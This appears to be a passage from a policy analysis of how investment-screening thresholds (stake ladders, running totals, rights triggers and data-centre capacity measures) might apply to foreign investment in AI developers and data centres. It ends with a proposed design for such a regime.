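The simplest threshold is a fixed level, such as 25%. A ladder repeats the check at several levels. A third design adds up what an investor has bought over a period, whatever its total stake.

Suppose an investor goes from 9% to 49% in ten purchases of four percentage points, six months apart. Four possible rules would produce these filings:

| Rule | Filings | Stake after each notified purchase |
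|---|---|---|
| Any single purchase of at least 5 points | 0 | None |
| More than 25%, 50% or 75% | 1 | 29% |
| At least 20%, 25%, 40%, 50% or 75% | 3 | 21%, 25%, 41% |
| At least 10 points in 24 months, counting afresh after each filing | 3 | 21%, 33%, 45% |

The single-purchase rule fails completely. The ladder and the running total produce the same number of filings, but at different times. The ladder's levels mostly match changes in voting power, so officials review the purchases that matter most under company law. The running total spaces the reviews more evenly, though reaching 33% may give an investor little additional control.

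An investor can avoid filing under the running total by buying slowly. If it bought four points every 13 months, it would never buy more than eight points in any 24-month period and would reach 49% in just under ten years without a filing. Counting every purchase since the last clearance, with no time limit, would close this gap and restore the filings at 21%, 33% and 45%. Investors would then have to keep records for longer, and the rule would need to state whether sales reduce the total.

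Australian company law offers a realistic pace for slow purchases. An investor generally has to make a takeover bid, or get the other shareholders' approval, to go above 20% of a listed company. One exception lets an investor that has held at least 19% for six months add up to three percentage points every six months. This rule protects other shareholders and is separate from Australia's foreign investment screening. An investor that started at 19% and always bought the maximum would progress as follows:

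| Time since first purchase | Stake | British threshold passed | German level reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 22% | None | 20% |
| 6 months | 25% | None | 25% |
| 1 year | 28% | 25% | None |
| 3 years | 40% | None | 40% |
| 5 years | 52% | 50% | 50% |
| 9 years | 76% | 75% | 75% |

The investor needs five years to win a majority and nine to pass 75%. British officials would receive a filing after one year and then nothing for four years. Germany's additional threshold at 40% halves that gap, but even two years is a long time in an industry where Microsoft and OpenAI rewrote the terms of their partnership three times between January 2025 and April 2026.

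### Adding connected investors together

An investor can easily avoid a ladder of thresholds if it can divide its stake. Two funds with 24.5% each hold 49% together, but neither passes 25%. Every regime therefore needs rules on whose holdings to combine and how to count stakes held through other companies.

Officials can count an indirect stake by multiplying the percentages along the ownership chain, or by treating a majority owner as holding all of its subsidiary. American law uses both methods to test whether a foreign government is behind an investor, and the results can differ widely. In an example from GovInfo's official text, a foreign government owns 75% of Corporation B, which owns 51% of Corporation A, and A buys 30% of a sensitive American business. Because B owns a majority of A, the rules treat B's stake as 100% and the government's interest in A as 75%. That is above the 49%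 threshold, so a filing is compulsory. If B owned only 49% of A, the rules would multiply the two stakes to get 36.75%, and this duty to file would not apply.

A difference of two percentage points in the middle of the ownership chain therefore determines whether this rule requires a filing with CFIUS. Full attribution at a lower threshold, as in Germany, leaves investors less room to structure their holdings to avoid a filing, but it overstates the power of an investor that holds 30% of a fund and has little say over how the fund votes.

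Combining the holdings of separate investors is harder still, because a buyer may not know what others hold or who finances them. A duty to file can reasonably cover companies with the same parent. For looser connections, such as funds that share some backers, it seems fairer to let officials combine the holdings without punishing investors for failing to predict this.

### Rights as triggers

Neither Britain nor Germany requires a filing on the basis of contracts or board seats alone, because investors may be unable to tell in advance whether they meet such tests. The American rules suggest that this objection applies to only some rights. An investor can check whether it has a board observer, even though it cannot be certain whether it has "material influence".

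The American list also includes involvement in "substantive decisionmaking", which is less clear-cut. GovInfo's text defines it through subjects such as licences, supply arrangements, the location and budget of research, and cyber security. In one example, a investor with 4% of a port operator has the right to approve which customers use a terminal, which counts as involvement, whereas a right to decide who claims certain tax credits does not. In a further example, from CustomsMobile, a 4% investor has only the right to be consulted on licences of a critical technology.

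These examples apply well to AI. A shareholder with 4% of a data-centre company and a say over which developers get its chips would be in much the same position as the investor in the port. The German rule would probably not cover this shareholder, because it requires that an investor's rights give it as much say as holding the relevant threshold share of votes would.

A rights test can also apply to the person who gets access to the technology. In one of eCFR's examples, an investment fund with American managers takes 10% of a sensitive business and a board seat, and is exempt from mandatory filing. One of the fund's foreign investors then receives the company's confidential technical information. That investor's indirect investment does require a filing.

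The main weakness is secrecy, since such rights may appear only in a private agreement. Lawyers also have a reason to draft agreements that avoid the listed rights, for example by replacing the board observer with a weekly telephone call. The call might still count as access to technical information, but officials would find that harder to prove.

### Adding up capacity

For data centres, a government can measure the total capacity a buyer ends up controlling instead of its share of each company. For example, a foreign group that bought 15 companies one after another, each with a single 70 MW site, would control 1,050 MW.

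| Rule | Filings | Purchases notified |
|---|---|---|
| Sites of at least 100 MW | 0 | None |
| Every 500 MW in total | 2 | Eighth (560 MW) and fifteenth (1,050 MW) |
| Every site, whatever its size | 15 | All |

The first rule would let the group acquire more than a gigawatt unnoticed. The second applies to data centres the method Britain plans to use for power companies, and the third resembles the rule Britain plans for data centres.

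Requiring two filings instead of 15 greatly reduces the paperwork, but the first review doesn't come until the eighth purchase. Officials could then block 70 MW, while the group would keep the 490 MW it already had. A look-back power helps if the purchases came quickly. A group that bought one site a year would make its eighth purchase seven years after its first. By then, the British five-year limit would prevent officials from reviewing the first two purchases, and it would soon rule out the third. A lower starting point, such as 200 MW, would bring the first review forward to the third purchase.

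Partial stakes are also difficult to count. If an investor holds 24% of ten operators with 200 MW each, a rule that counts only companies it controls gives zero. Counting its proportionate share gives 480 MW, just below the threshold. Counting each operator in full gives 2,000 MW and four filings. This last method overstates what the investor can do today, but it would alert officials to an investor with stakes across the sector.

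Owners can also expand without buying anything. A group with seven sites of 70 MW could enlarge each to 150 MW, raising its total from 490 MW to 1,050 MW. If only purchases can trigger a filing, officials would learn of this growth only if the group later bought a company.

Such a rule can be limited by what a company does as well as by its size, and the UK Government's planned changes use different tests for different sectors. It intends to apply a minimum size to smaller water companies and a £5 million turnover threshold to providers of certain telecoms facilities, but to cover every landing station for submarine cables regardless of turnover. When respondents warned that removing another turnover test would bring in small cable repair firms, it decided to cover only those that operate a repair vessel for subsea cables. Repair and maintenance inside landing stations will be covered only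 if the work requires access to the network or service.

Function would also be a good test for data centres, but a landlord may not know what its tenants run, and tenants can change their use more quickly and easily than a cable repair company can acquire a ship.

### Megawatts, chips or operations per second

A capacity threshold needs a unit, and the choice affects how quickly it goes out of date. Take a 70 MW site whose AI chips each draw 1.4 kW, including cooling and networking, and perform 400 trillion useful operations a second. The owner later replaces them with chips that do three times as much work but draw 2.1 kW. The figures are invented, but the direction is realistic:

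| Measure | Before the refit | After the refit |
|---|---|---|
| Power | 70 MW | 70 MW |
| Chips | 50,000 | About 33,000 |
| Useful operations per second | 2 × 10¹⁹ | 4 × 10¹⁹ |
| Time to train a model with 10²⁶ operations | 58 days | 29 days |

The site can now train a model in half the time, but a threshold in megawatts would apply to it exactly as before. A threshold of 40,000 chips would have covered the old site but would miss the faster new one. Only a measure in operations per second would reflect the improvement.

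**Megawatts** are the easiest measure to check, because an operator has a grid connection and an electricity bill. They are a good measure of an owner's hold over scarce sites and power, which was the main concern with Global Switch's London campus. But they are less useful for estimating what a customer could train at a site, and become less so with each generation of chips. They also include power for ordinary servers that have little to do with AI.

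**Chip counts** roughly measure what developers buy and what export officials already license. But the law must specify which chips it covers, and the list must be updated as new chips appear. Otherwise, a buyer could stay below the threshold by using fewer, better chips.

**Operations per second** are the closest measure of capability, but a fixed threshold would become stricter over time rather than looser. As chips improve, a threshold that once covered only the largest AI clusters would reach ordinary commercial sites, and filings for harmless transactions would increase until the government raised the threshold. The law would also have to specify the numerical precision, because many chips perform more operations per second when they work with shorter numbers. Officials would also need to choose between a chip's rated speed and the lower speed it achieves in practice.

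Units of capacity don't measure how long a site runs. A site a tenth as large could complete the same training run in about 19 months. A government worried about particular models therefore has to look at the total operations used in training, as the EU's AI Act does, and use capacity for questions about who controls supply.

### Coverage and the number of filings

Each extra trigger adds work for companies and officials, but the national totals suggest that the number of ownership steps is not the main cause of the workload. Germany received 339 filings in 2025, about 30% more than the year before, according to the law firm BCLP's article *UK Investment Screening* (2026). France received 417, up from 392 in 2024. The UK, which has fewer ownership steps than Germany, received 1,324 in the year to March 2026.

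Much of the difference probably arises because the British rules require buyers of every nationality, including British ones, to file. Of the notifications that officials accepted, 72% involved a buyer with a link to the UK. If the same share applied to all notifications, only about 370 would have had no such link, which is close to the German total. This comparison is rough because the years and sector lists differ, and some buyers with British links also have foreign owners. Still, it suggests that Britain could add a step at 40% without a large increase in filings, particularly if it reduced filings from harmless domestic deals.

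A screening regime could exempt buyers with no significant foreign owner, but officials would then have to trust companies to trace their own ownership correctly.

The law firms BCLP and Norton Rose Fulbright take the growth in the British total as further evidence that the regime may be too broad. The UK Government interprets the total differently. It has narrowed some sector descriptions but refuses to create gaps in coverage. It rejected a list of exclusions for suppliers to the emergency services because the sector is too varied, and it kept its broad description of synthetic biology partly because that sector produces few notifications.

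BCLP found no call-ins in synthetic biology in 2025–26. A sector description that produces few filings costs little, but it may also bring little benefit. Prohibitions alone would be too strict a test of that benefit, since ministers had blocked only eight deals under the Act by June 2026. Conditions imposed on deals also count, and some buyers who are unlikely to win approval presumably never propose a deal.

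Certainty may matter as much to investors as the number of filings, because they can plan for a known filing more easily than for a vague risk that lasts five years. According to the recitals to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1386 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), companies should be able to find out whether their government considers them critical, if necessary by contacting the authority.

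### Before, during or after the deal

The timing of a review matters more for model weights than for most assets. A two-terabyte file takes about 27 minutes to copy over a ten-gigabit-per-second connection. A British initial review can take 41 working days, including the average 11 days officials need to accept the notification. A review that starts after the buyer has access may therefore be useless, however quickly officials work.

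Late intervention can also be "disproportionately burdensome", as the European Union says in the recitals. Investors bear part of that burden, because a company that must sell a business it has already integrated loses more than one that never bought it.

Requiring advance approval delays funding for a developer that urgently needs money. Letting the investor pay for its shares at once, but withholding information, votes and board rights until the review ended, would reduce this problem. American rules do not allow this when filing is compulsory, because the transfer of the shares already counts as completion under the Treasury guidance quoted by Covington (2023). The rule is defensible because a developer that has already spent an investor's money may find it hard to refuse the investor's informal requests. Delaying these rights also protects the weights only if someone checks that the investor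 has no access.

Short notices are a middle option. CFIUS declarations are generally no longer than five pages, according to the U.S. Treasury's *Provisions Pertaining to Certain Investments in the United States by Foreign Persons* (2019), and CFIUS has 30 days to respond. It can clear the deal, ask for a full notice or start its own review. It can also tell the parties that it cannot reach a conclusion, in which case they may complete the deal, but without the protection of a clearance. Five pages should usually be enough for officials to decide whether they need to know more about an observer's seat or a new holding company.

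Penalties affect whether companies file. The fine for failing to make a mandatory US filing can be as high as the value of the transaction, according to the U.S. Treasury. In 2025, the Netherlands imposed its first fine for completing a deal without the required filing, BCLP reports, while the UK has yet to impose one.

Look-back powers remain useful for shares and buildings, which an owner can sell or return. The American power lasts the longest. Under the text on GovInfo, CFIUS members generally have three years after a deal is completed to file a notice themselves, but the committee's chair can file one later. Finding the deal is the harder problem. EU authorities will have to publish contact details so that companies, trade unions and others can report an investment in confidence, which could lead to a review. An engineer who notices that a minority shareholder has received a copy of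 the weights could report it this way, long before any public register showed a change.

### A possible combination

The following design is a proposal. None of the five regimes uses it, and nobody has tested its effect on filings.

- **Prior approval** when a group's combined stake reaches 25%, 40%, 50% or 75%, and when any foreign company gains a right to receive a copy of a powerful model's weights, even without buying shares.
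- **A five-page notice and a 30-day wait** when a foreign investor gains a board seat, an observer, a veto or confidential technical information, or when its group adds a company in a new country to the ownership chain.
- **A yearly statement, with no waiting period,** from foreign groups that own at least 10% of a listed AI developer or control at least 100 MW of data-centre capacity in total. It would list their holdings, special rights, capacity and large computing contracts.

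In the example at the start, the group would need approval at 26% and again at 49%, for the second fund's purchase, and for the licence if it included a copy of the weights. The observer and the new holding company would each require a short notice. The move from 9% to 19% would appear only in the yearly statement. That makes four full reviews, the same number as in Germany, but one would cover the licence, which German screening probably misses.

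The yearly statement is meant to cover changes that involve no deal, such as expanding existing sites. It would give officials information but no new power to reopen a clearance, so investors would keep most of their certainty. The government would have to use export controls or other laws if a company it had already cleared became dangerous.

The proposal depends on a workable definition of "powerful", which a threshold based on training operations cannot provide by itself. The proposal would also add paperwork for minority investors, some of whom might invest elsewhere. A group trying to hide a transfer would leave it out of its statement, but the omission would be an offence that officials could prove more easily than an intention to evade review.
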